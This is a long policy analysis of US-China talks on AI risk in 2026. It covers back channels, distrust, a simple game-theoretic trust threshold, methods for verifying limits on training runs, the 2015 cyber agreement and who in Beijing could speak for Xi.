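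But once a channel is known to exist, its content is more likely to leak, because reporters know whom to call. The Tufts report describes half-secret talks that raise expectations and then stall, while the mediator, who cannot reveal which side is obstructing, takes the blame.

Supporters of known talks also have to defend them in public. After Trump and Xi announced the AI dialogue in May, former American officials argued that it would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, South China Morning Post). That is a good argument to put to a sceptical Congress, but Chinese officials could read it too, and it gave them a reason to tell the Americans as little as possible.

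## Distrust: what a private promise can prove

Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, was one of the former officials who argued in July that Washington should talk to China about AI. Chow reported that she asked a San Francisco audience whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Such remarks feed suspicion that even a back channel that never leaked would have to overcome, because each leader must decide whether to believe what the other's envoy promises.

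### What Beijing suspects

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". China is behind, so a rule that froze both countries where they stand would preserve the American lead. McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" through which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think concessions to Washington helped bring about the Soviet Union's decline.

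American policy gives them further grounds for distrust. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the export controls to two ideas: that governments could manage AI by restricting the chips it runs on, and that Washington should exploit "choke point" technologies. It argues that a proposal for governing AI gradually became a policy aimed at China. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, adds that American officials now use export controls to decide which models the public may use and which are reserved for approved customers. In September, a column in Jewish World Review cited a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai rules out "being folded passively" into risk assessment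 systems that the United States alone defines.

Sullivan is the best-known American advocate of the talks, but he also ran the policy that Beijing resents. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) recalls working hard as national security adviser to keep the American lead. A Chinese official can believe he is sincere about the dangers and still notice that limits would favor the country that is ahead.

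Beijing also has reason to doubt that an American promise will last. Trump's team let Biden's AI dialogue lapse. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but his term ends in January 2029. On the same day, he told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence), according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). If an American envoy had privately offered limits that week, Xi would have had reason to doubt the offer because the president had publicly opposed them.

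### What Washington suspects

Americans who distrust Beijing suspect it of playing for time. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The request is reasonable if the aim is a calmer meeting. But if the two sides met every few months, the next meeting would always be close, and Washington could end up giving up new controls in return for only more talks. Xiao also acknowledges that Beijing has not publicly said what it wants from the dialogue.

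An April 2026 White House memo alleged "industrial-scale campaigns" in China to copy American models through distillation, although the Los Angeles Times noted that it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing them. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property and that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks, so the disagreement does not follow party lines.

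American officials also worry that Beijing will win easier terms by saying it is behind, according to the Los Angeles Times. They think it did this when it joined the World Trade Organization and again in the cybersecurity talks with Obama, and that American companies suffered as a result. This time the claim is largely true. McGuire, who wants tougher controls, estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms this year. But any chips Washington sold to China would strengthen it whether or not it kept its side of the bargain. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) want the United States to reject any trade of "chips for safety", as it did in 2024.

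### The case for refusing and the case for talking

McGuire worked on arms control with Russia before he joined Biden's White House. He thinks Beijing cares most about catching up, uses safety talks to seek technology, and has no reason to fear being caught cheating. He writes that an agreement limiting Chinese AI would be "impossible to verify" and that China would probably break it. He would allow a dialogue confined to safety, but would tighten export controls until the American lead grew from about eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks Beijing would then be frightened enough to accept limits, and would keep them because superior American models could help expose cheating.

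This plan depends on pressure working for long enough. Kyle Chan, speaking in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), agrees that export controls slow Chinese labs today, but says they have also pushed China to build its own chip industry. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, of the Asia Society, describes a Chinese food delivery company that trained a model on 50,000 Huawei chips and came within a few months of the American leaders. If he is right, the controls may stop working before the gap frightens anyone. They would also convince Beijing that the safety talks were part of an effort to contain it. In reply to McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander favor talks on reducing particular risks over negotiations to limit either country's AI.

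McGuire also argues that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Within nine months they had signed a hotline agreement and a partial test ban. China, he says, has never had such a fright. He is right about the hotline, but the two countries had already signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which banned nuclear explosions on the continent and let each inspect the other's bases. They gave up little by signing it, since neither had weapons there.

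Aalok Mehta of CSIS gives a different reason for Washington's reluctance. He told the Los Angeles Times that policymakers see AI as a winner-take-all race. On that view, an agreement would be unattractive even if China kept its word, because slowing down would mean giving up the chance to win.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that a partner can leave an agreement openly or stay in it and cheat. Its example of an open exit is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of five powers. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later. The other navies had time to respond, and battleships took years to build. But a government that left an AI agreement might already have a new model ready.

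Sullivan replies to the sceptics that competition makes talks more necessary, since both countries could suffer from terrorists, accidents or a system that nobody controls. He points out that the one sentence agreed in Lima took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China visibly differed from Moscow by accepting it. China's willingness to accept this small diplomatic disadvantage for a promise that nobody could check is some of the best evidence that it takes such promises seriously.

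Xiao's most persuasive argument is that the less the two governments trust each other, the more they need a way to ask each other about accidents. An AI system might raise a false alarm or attack a network by mistake. A government that distrusts its rival will be inclined to see the accident as an attack, and it will have little time to find out whether it was one. R. David Edelman, Obama's chief cyber diplomat, gave a military example on the Brookings podcast. He imagined a downed plane, or an anti-aircraft system containing some AI, with nobody able to explain what had happened.

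Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, said at a meeting in Paris in February 2025 that relations were getting worse as the science advanced, and that this damaged efforts to manage the risks together. In remarks published by China-US Focus, she answered the complaint that China lacks an AI safety institute by saying that the government-supported Chinese AI Safety and Development Network is equivalent to one. The network gives foreign experts somebody to talk to, but it doesn't show that a Chinese lab would stop a project. Graylin calls the belief that China would never slow down "complete BS" and notes that regulators have checked 700 or 800 Chinese models before release. Those checks deal mostly with content, so they are better evidence that Beijing can control its companies than that it would hold them back for the sake of an agreement with Washington.

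### When to cooperate with a rival who may cheat

Suppose two governments are considering an agreement to limit some dangerous kind of AI, and each can either keep it or quietly break it. A government gets *R* if both keep the agreement, *T* if it cheats while the other keeps it, *S* if it keeps the agreement while the other cheats, and *P* if neither limits itself. Its trust, *q*, is the probability it gives to the other side keeping the agreement.

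Keeping the agreement is worth *qR* + (1 − *q*)*S* on average, and breaking it is worth *qT* + (1 − *q*)*P*. If *R* is greater than *T*, keeping it is at least as good when

*q* ≥ (*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)).

The numerator, *P* − *S*, is the loss from being cheated, and *R* − *T* is the advantage of dealing honestly with an honest partner. With illustrative values of *R* = 4, *T* = 3, *P* = 2 and *S* = 0, the threshold is 2/3, or about 67 per cent. A government that thinks the other side is 60 per cent likely to keep its word should therefore refuse, even though both sides would gain from an agreement that held.

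Checks reduce the harm of being cheated, because a government that discovers cheating early can restart its own programme before it falls far behind. If this raises *S* from 0 to 1, the threshold drops to 0.5, and a government with 60 per cent trust should now cooperate.

Private talk can raise trust, but it doesn't reduce the harm if that trust is misplaced. An envoy who explains candidly what his leader fears may raise the other side's trust from 0.6 to 0.7, which is enough for an agreement even without checks. A new president or a newspaper story about spying can push trust back down, and then the agreement fails. Selling chips in return for a promise increases the risk, because the buyer keeps them if it cheats. If that lowers *S* to −2, the threshold rises to 0.8.

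A shared danger can raise *R*, as the Soviet threat did for Washington and Beijing in 1971. The policymakers whom Mehta describes think *T* is higher still. If winning alone is worth 5, cheating is better whatever the other side does, and no amount of trust justifies cooperation. Checks can change this if a cheat who is caught ends up worse off, say with 1 instead of 5. Cheating a loyal partner is then worth less than 4 on average once the chance of being caught exceeds a quarter. If the chance is one half, cheating is worth 3, and the threshold is again 0.67.

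A commentary in China-US Focus calls "strategic mutual trust" on AI unrealistic and recommends limited cooperation, such as sharing information about system failures. The formula supports this approach. A government that reports an accident and hears nothing in return loses some pride and perhaps some information, but it has not stopped building anything. Because it loses little if the other side cheats, it doesn't need much trust to take part.

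### What each side could check

American analysts could count Soviet missile silos because silos were large and fixed, took a long time to dig, and held one missile each. A data centre is also large and fixed, but a photograph of its roof doesn't show what the chips are doing. The same machines can answer customers' questions today and train a new model tomorrow, and the finished model is a file that one person can copy. Checking a training run is therefore more like counting the warheads under a missile's nose cone, which satellites could not do in 1972. Sullivan similarly compares counting warheads with counting algorithms. In China, Sun's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* lists verification among the obstacles to cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons.

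Satellites are still useful for finding the buildings. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. In a study of only the largest facilities, the research organisation Epoch AI identified sites that house about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could track new chips, because only a few firms can make the most advanced ones and their components. As the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls, they expect hidden capacity to be the first problem that defeats inspectors.

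Someone who knows where a data centre is still has to find out whether it is training a model. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm as it drifts, using a power meter the operator does not control. In simulations, it caught at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. The paper also tests eight ways of hiding a run. Only extreme changes in the amount of work done at each step were effective, and a day's observation still caught at least 87 per cent of those runs. In small-scale tests, hiding a run this way also forced the operator to use between 93 and 267 per cent more computing power for the same result.

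All the power data came from a computer model, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms. But if real meters performed half as well, they would easily exceed the one-in-four chance of detection that deterred the cheat in the example above. Getting permission to install them is the harder problem. Kissinger's side could photograph silos from orbit without asking, but a Chinese inspector would need an American company to let him fit a meter to its power supply, and the company would want to know why. So even if the envoys negotiated such checks in secret, the checks couldn't stay secret once the meters arrived.

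A meter also doesn't show what the model has learned. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND, an American research institute, describes devices that could help, including chips that record what they have run and taps on the cables between them. It concludes that cheats could probably get around these devices until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage need less preparation, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the authenticity of model tests as a separate problem, which matters for Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on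 research itself.

| What a government wants to know | How it could check | Needs the other side's consent? | State of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, permits and company records | No | Works above about 10 megawatts |
| Whether a known site is training a model | Power meter outside the operator's control | Yes | Works in simulation |
| Which model it trained | Records from chips, or taps on the cables between them | Yes | Needs more research |
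| Whether a test result is genuine | The same devices, used during the test | Yes | Needs more research |
| Whether a secret project exists | Whistleblowers, interviews and espionage | Only for interviews and formal whistleblower schemes | Available now, with uncertain results |

In late 2026, each government could check the other's promises about the location of very large data centres without much help, but neither could yet check a promise to test a model for a month before release unless the labs let foreigners watch the tests.

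### Promises that the other side could expose

In *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (2013), Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist at Columbia University, explains why she thinks a secret promise can sometimes be credible without inspectors, even though voters can't punish a leader for breaking a promise they don't know about. If a leader secretly promises something that his own party or allies would hate, the other side can embarrass him by publishing it. A leader who was only pretending would have less reason to take that risk, so the offer is evidence that he is serious.

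Suppose Chinese leaders think an American president is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about a deal. They also think he would risk making a compromising private offer with probability 0.8 if he is sincere and 0.3 if he is not. If he makes the offer, they should raise their estimate of his sincerity from 0.5 to 0.4/0.55, or about 0.73, which is above the threshold of 0.67. If publication would not harm him, he would be equally willing to make the offer whether or not he was sincere, and their estimate should stay at 0.5.

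Kissinger's promises on Taiwan fit this argument well. Zhou could have published them in 1971, and conservatives would have attacked Nixon with an election a year away. But Zhou wanted the new relationship as much as Nixon did, so publishing them would have hurt him too. Nixon's willingness to take that risk was good evidence of what he intended in 1971 but not of what Ford would do.

For AI, the argument applies best to an American concession on chips, which many members of Congress would attack. But even that signal is weaker than Nixon's. Trump has already publicly allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, so a leaked offer of something better would embarrass him less than it would have embarrassed Biden. Most other AI promises would do a president little harm if they leaked. American voters would not punish a president for secretly agreeing to keep humans in charge of weapons or to test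 models carefully, so secrecy adds nothing to the credibility of those promises.

Washington would learn less from a Chinese promise made in the same way. If Xi privately agreed to stop Chinese labs from distilling American models and Trump revealed it, Xi might lose face, but China's censors could keep most of the story from the public and its diplomats could deny the rest, especially if the promise was unwritten. Even if exposure proved that Xi had made the promise, it would not show whether the labs had stopped distilling American models.

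### The 2015 hacking agreement

The two governments have already tried to settle a dispute in which cheating was easy to deny. American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers stole their designs and business plans. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army with such thefts, and Beijing suspended a joint working group on cybersecurity. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from their work. At the end of August, less than a month before Xi's state visit, The Washington Post reported that officials were preparing to use the order against Chinese companies.

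Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Politburo member responsible for the police and internal security, to Washington as his special envoy. From 9 to 12 September Meng met Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, and the heads of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. The talks were private, but unlike Kissinger's, they involved several American departments. The Washington Post later reported that, shortly before Xi's visit, Chinese police had arrested a handful of hackers whom American officials had identified.

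Obama and Xi announced their agreement on 25 September. Under it, neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Each would respond to the other's requests for help with investigations, senior officials would meet twice a year, and a hotline would handle requests that ran into difficulty. The agreement did not cover spying on governments, such as the recent theft of more than 21 million people's personal records from the US Office of Personnel Management.

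Washington needed little trust to accept these terms. It maintained that it did not steal trade secrets for American companies, so it gave up only some planned sanctions, which it could still impose later. In the formula, *S* was only slightly below *P*. With *P* at 2, *S* at 1.8 and the other values as before, the threshold is about 0.17. The threat of sanctions reduced *T* for Beijing by making theft less rewarding if the Americans found out.

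They had a good chance of finding out, because the stolen files were on American companies' own computers. In June 2016 FireEye, an American security firm that companies hire to investigate intrusions, reported on 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. The number of networks these groups were actively breaking into fell from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But FireEye dated the decline from the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement, and suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and the American government's response. The agreement may have helped to keep the number low, but it cannot explain most of the fall. Some of the remaining hackers may also have become better at hiding.

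Other evidence was less encouraging. CrowdStrike, another American security firm, reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven technology and pharmaceutical companies, starting the day after the announcement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement, but that attacks had dropped dramatically after it. A month later American prosecutors charged two men with breaking into firms that managed other companies' computer systems, and said that the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The civilian intelligence service seemed to have taken over the thefts that the army had carried out before 2014.

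The threat of punishment had probably done more than Meng's promise to curb the hacking. In 2018 Trump imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over the theft of American technology, and after that Beijing had less to lose by cheating. The tariffs cannot fully explain the rise in hacking, which had begun before they were imposed.

In 2015, American investigators could look for traces of intrusions on American computers. An AI agreement would usually lack that advantage, because a forbidden training run in China leaves no such traces. Distillation is an exception, because a Chinese lab that copies an American model this way has to send it a very large number of questions, and the American company can look for the pattern in its own records. The company would still struggle to prove who sent the questions, as FireEye did with the intrusions it studied, but it could notice, without an inspector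 in China, whether they had stopped.

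## Whether China's centralised rule helps or hinders

When Meng Jianzhu came to Washington in 2015 to discuss hacking, he oversaw China's police and could carry out part of what he promised himself. No Chinese minister has similar authority over AI. Several party and government bodies share responsibility for it, and only Xi Jinping has authority over all of them. An American envoy therefore has to work out whether their Chinese counterpart speaks for one ministry or for Xi.

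### How Beijing decides

Xi leads the Communist Party and its top body, the seven-man Politburo Standing Committee. Below the committee, party commissions set the direction in each field, and ministries turn it into rules. Xi chairs the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, and Wang Yi runs its office as well as the foreign ministry. In 2023, the party revived a science and technology commission under Ding Xuexiang, a Standing Committee member. Xi once chaired the cyberspace commission, but his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now does, according to *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment. Sheehan warns that outsiders can see little of the rivalry between these bodies and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

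| Body | Work on AI | Senior leader over it | Part in the US–China talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Foreign Affairs Commission | Directs foreign policy | Xi, with Wang Yi running the office | Took part in Geneva, 2024 |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | AI diplomacy, through its arms control department | Wang Yi | Led the Geneva delegation |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the leadership on where the science is going | Ding Xuexiang | Took part in Geneva |
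| Cyberspace Administration | Writes and enforces most binding rules | Cai Qi | Took part in Geneva |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial uses and technical standards | Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier | Took part in Geneva |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, and coordination of AI policy between ministries | Ding Xuexiang, with close ties to He Lifeng | Took part in Geneva |
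| Ministries of finance and commerce | Little direct role, apart from export controls | Ding Xuexiang (finance), He Lifeng (trade talks) | Helped to set up and announce the 2026 talks |

In Geneva, officials from six of these bodies met Americans from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, the foreign ministry department head who led the Chinese side, could speak for his ministry but had no authority over the internet regulator or the economic planners in his delegation.

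Beijing handled the 2026 talks differently. Before Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue, Washington was still waiting for Beijing to name a counterpart for Bessent, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*. Meanwhile, Liao Min, a vice finance minister, was discussing how to set up a channel. In September the counterpart turned out to be He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles trade with the United States. He and Bessent established the dialogue as heads of the two trade teams, according to the commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. In November United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November for the next session, again under the trade consultations.

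The Chinese side thus went from a department head to a member of the Politburo, the party's wider leadership of about two dozen people. It also handed AI to officials who mostly deal with tariffs. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who know how to test a model often lack the power to decide anything, and those with the power often lack the expertise. Sheehan reports that the Chinese officials best able to talk to Americans likewise seldom hold real power, while those who do have little experience with foreigners.

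Xi's authority does not stop the ministries from competing. In 2024 Beijing wanted an invitation to a new international network of AI safety institutes, and foreign experts said it would first need an institute of its own. According to Sheehan, the bureaucracy spent months debating whether to create one, while departments tried to win control of it. The result was an association of existing organisations, apparently under the NDRC. Chinese representatives launched it in Paris in February 2025. Fu Ying presented it there as equivalent to a safety institute, but Sheehan thinks its powers are not comparable.

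### The case for dealing with one man

Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, described international bargaining as a two-level game in which envoys look for terms that both sides can accept and each leader has to get those terms approved at home. Putnam called the range of deals that would win approval at home a "win-set", and the two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

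Centralised rule can make agreements possible because Xi can overrule colleagues who would reject them. Suppose possible deals on chips and AI safety are scored from 0 to 10 by how well China does out of them. If the US Congress would tolerate anything up to 4 and Xi would accept anything from 3, a deal between 3 and 4 is possible. If Xi also needed the consent of colleagues who insisted on at least 5, no deal would be possible.

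The same freedom weakens Xi's bargaining position. If American negotiators know that he could accept 3, they will hold out for 3. Trump can truthfully reply that Congress would never accept more than 4. Chinese leaders therefore have a reason to hide how much freedom they have, and citing public opinion is one way to do it. Jessica Chen Weiss, in *Powerful Patriots* (2014), shows how they let anti-American protests grow in 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and prevented them in 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. An envoy who hears that the Chinese public will not accept something should remember that the party has a large influence on how the public responds.

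The best evidence from AI diplomacy that Xi can reverse course is the Lima statement of November 2024, which he affirmed four months after China had suspended nuclear arms talks. Nobody in Beijing had to win a vote first, and nobody could challenge the statement in court afterwards, as American companies challenged Obama's climate rules. Xi also reversed course at home in December 2022, when his government dropped most of its strict Covid controls within weeks, after defending them for almost three years.

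Chinese officials also seem to leak less. Most disclosures about the 2026 talks came from Americans, some of them speaking on television. If five of the ten insiders in the illustrative leak model were Chinese and never talked, the chance of exposure over six months would fall from 0.26 to 0.14. But at least one Chinese official has talked, telling Sevastopulo which themes Wang had pressed on Sullivan. Five unnamed people also told Reuters in July that AI talks would take place in September, but *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (Chen, 2026) doesn't give their nationality.

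Beijing openly prefers diplomacy between leaders. Its foreign ministry regularly says that head-of-state diplomacy has an "irreplaceable" role in guiding relations with the United States. When He Lifeng met Bessent in New York, the official account in China Daily described the talks as "guided by the important consensus" of the two heads of state. This wording protects subordinates, because an official who carries out something Xi has agreed to takes less risk than one who makes a proposal.

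The strongest reason to doubt that centralised rule helps is that Xi's promises may be hard to believe. Jessica Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argues that many dictatorships can make believable threats because a group of powerful insiders could remove a leader who backed down. Personal dictators and other leaders without such a group lack this source of credibility. Susan Shirk, a former American diplomat, described Xi's rule in 2018 as a return to personal leadership after decades in which the party's top officials shared power. If she is right, Xi can abandon a commitment on his own authority, and a Chinese envoy can point to no institution that would punish him for doing so.

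### What it costs in a negotiation

Concentrated power leaves Chinese envoys with little freedom to bargain. In Vienna, Malta and Bangkok, Wang pressed the same points on Taiwan and export controls, and insisted each time that Washington should not define the relationship as competition. Sullivan failed to persuade him that competition and cooperation could coexist. But an American official told Sevastopulo that the two men had put aside their talking points for an unusually deep strategic conversation. They also arranged the exchange of sanctions relief for action on fentanyl.

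Dobrynin had little freedom either, since he had to refer even small changes in the 1971 statement to Moscow. The method worked because he carried messages accurately and the text was short. It would work less well for a long technical agreement on how to test models, where the envoys would have to settle dozens of details. They could agree on the principle and leave the details to experts, as Kissinger and Dobrynin did, but the experts would then find whatever the envoys had left unclear.

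A more worrying possibility is that bad news does not reach Xi. Shirk argues in *Overreach* (2023) that Chinese officials compete to show loyalty by carrying his policies too far, and hesitate to report the harm they cause. Tyler Jost compares how leaders organise their advisers in *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), and finds that leaders misjudge international crises more often when they shut their bureaucrats out or keep agencies from sharing what they know.

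There are signs that Xi has been poorly informed in his dealings with Washington. Sevastopulo reports that Xi told Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, that the United States was trying to goad China into attacking Taiwan. American officials thought this paranoid, and Sullivan denied it at the Vienna meeting. In June 2023 Biden said that Xi had not known about the spy balloon, but he offered no proof. Xi may also have made the accusation to von der Leyen as a deliberate attempt to make Europeans doubt American policy.

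On AI, the evidence points the other way. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session where a computer scientist lectured the members and Xi spoke of risks the country had never faced before. The same year, the internet regulator's technical bodies published a list of AI dangers that includes loss of human control, and Sheehan says they are now turning it into standards. China's spy chief has also published a warning. These officials can raise the dangers of AI because Xi has raised them himself. It would be harder to tell him something he did not want to hear, such as that a favoured Chinese lab had lost control of a model, or that China still needed American chips because its own were too weak. A back channel can help with news of the lab's failure, because an American envoy has no career in Beijing to protect. But the envoy still depends on his Chinese counterpart to pass the message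 on without softening it.

Envoys can also disappear. Qin Gang, who became foreign minister at the end of 2022, helped repair relations after the balloon incident. He disappeared from public view in June 2023, and Beijing removed him a month later without explanation. Li Shangfu lost his post as defence minister that October. Liu Jianchao, who managed the party's foreign contacts and had visited Washington and New York in early 2024, disappeared from public view in the summer of 2025, and newspapers reported that the authorities had detained him. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the general who had received Sullivan in Beijing.

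Qin's removal did little visible harm to US–China diplomacy. Wang took over the ministry the same day, met Sullivan in Malta less than two months later, and prepared the Woodside summit. But Wang's appointment was public. If the envoy in a secret channel were removed, the Americans could not tell whether Xi had rejected the message or only the envoy, and they could hardly ask the foreign ministry. The remaining Chinese officials would have seen a colleague removed after private meetings with Americans, and would have good reason to stick to a script. Having two people on each side who know the whole story would reduce the Americans' uncertainty, but Chinese officials would still have reason to be cautious.

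Beijing cuts off contact to show displeasure. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, it froze military talks, including the regular meetings on safety at sea, until the Woodside summit 15 months later, and suspended cooperation on climate and drugs. It could easily suspend a dialogue on AI over a weapons sale to Taiwan.

Washington has done this too, in an episode that supports the case for secret channels. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, George H. W. Bush banned high-level visits to China, then secretly sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, to Beijing. Shi describes how Nixon and Kissinger followed that autumn on separate "fact-finding" trips with Bush's approval. Nixon urged Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, to rise above the acrimony. When leaders have publicly cut contacts but still want to talk, a secret channel may be the only one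 they can use. Beijing made the same calculation in 2023 when it let Cui Tiankai travel after the balloon incident.

Some contacts have recently continued despite a dispute. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* reports that officers met from 18 to 20 November 2026 under the same maritime agreement that Beijing had frozen in 2022. On 17 November, China had threatened countermeasures against new American chip rules, but it held the talks anyway. Cancelling them in the week of a summit would have been awkward, though, so this is weak evidence that contacts can survive disputes.

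Finally, Chinese officials tend to wait for the leaders. The Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate, and Xi endorsed it when he next met Biden. Trump and Xi agreed on AI talks in May 2026, but the first session took place four months later, in the week Xi came to Washington. Similarly, the two leaders' May meeting led to a Board of Trade, which first met on 13 November, six days before they met again, according to The Straits Times. The governments had still not announced when the tariff cuts it was to supervise would begin.

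Waiting for a summit can help an envoy, because the summit gives both bureaucracies a deadline. The delay also mattered less in 2026, when the leaders met every few months. In an ordinary year they might meet only once, and labs now release new models much more often than that. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits are useful if they build institutions that spare the presidents from settling every dispute. By that standard, an incident line that can't start working without a summit falls short.

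### Mao and Zhou in 1971

Mao Zedong's rule was more personal than Xi's, and China was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution, yet the back channel to Washington worked. In April 1971 the foreign ministry recommended against inviting the American table tennis team. Mao approved the advice, then reversed his decision late at night, faster than any committee could have.

Zhou Enlai prepared more carefully than that story suggests. He chaired a Politburo meeting on 26 May that set out China's terms for the talks, and Mao approved them. Zhou could speak to Kissinger for hours without notes because he knew what Mao would accept. The historian Chen Jian describes in *Mao's China and the Cold War* (2001) how Zhou reported to Mao after the first day. Mao told him that Taiwan could wait, since nobody was fighting there, while people were dying in Vietnam. Zhou changed his approach the next morning.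 He could get new instructions overnight because Mao was only a short drive away.

Mao had also made sure he heard unwelcome ideas. In 1969 he asked four marshals who had lost influence in the Cultural Revolution to study world politics, and he encouraged them to think freely. One of them, Chen Yi, went beyond their written report and suggested high-level talks with the United States. An equivalent today would be a small group of scientists and generals whom Xi asked for their honest opinion on AI, and outsiders wouldn't know whether such a group existed.

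The channel even survived the loss of Lin Biao, Mao's chosen successor and the second most powerful man in China. Lin died in a plane crash in September 1971 while fleeing the country, two months after Kissinger's visit. Kissinger returned to Beijing in October as planned, and the policy did not change because Mao still supported it.

After Kissinger visited in November 1973, Mao had the Politburo criticise Zhou at length for being too soft in the talks, although Zhou had done what Mao asked of him for two years and was already ill with cancer. Chinese officials know this history, and those who might serve as Xi's envoy have seen more recent examples.

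### Who could speak for Xi

Wang Yi has the most experience. Chinese and American officials both told Sevastopulo that the strategic channel worked partly because of Wang's and Sullivan's personalities. Wang made his points forcefully but wanted Sullivan to understand them. His predecessor, Yang Jiechi, had exchanged angry public rebukes with the American delegation in Alaska in 2021. Wang's Politburo seat and two posts would let him speak for the foreign policy system. He has less influence over the bodies that regulate AI, and he treats AI as a matter of world governance. In October he called for the two countries to discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Global rules are a poor starting point for a private bargain about two countries' labs. Wang is also 73 and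 may retire at the next Party Congress, in autumn 2027.

He Lifeng already has the job in public. He has known Xi since they both worked in Fujian province in the 1980s, he deals with Bessent regularly, and he used to run the NDRC, which a protégé now leads. Sheehan regards him as Bessent's most logical counterpart. He could bring the NDRC's coordinating role into the talks, although Beijing has never made that role public and Sheehan doesn't know how well it works. The drawback is that he also handles trade, so any private conversation with him about AI would soon turn to chips. But if an envoy did want to discuss chips, He Lifeng would be the right person to see, and they could talk during a routine trade round without attracting much attention.

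Cai Qi comes closest to the position Kissinger held. *Uncle Cai's growing empire* (Polk, 2026) describes him as the party's fifth-ranked official and an important decision-maker on national security. In June he also became head of the school that trains senior officials. He sees Xi constantly and supervises the internet regulator. He usually travels abroad with Xi, so he could meet an American in a side room at a summit without a cover story.

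Cai's part in the AI talks was only a rumour. In July MacCarthy and Schonander reported speculation that Beijing might send him to the first session, and worried that his presence would make a technical meeting political. He Lifeng led the session instead. Neither Cai nor the regulator under him has much experience of negotiating with foreign governments. Polk expects Cai to manage the political transition for Xi before the 2027 congress, which would leave little time for anything else. Cai would be better suited to carrying a single message of great importance than to months of bargaining.

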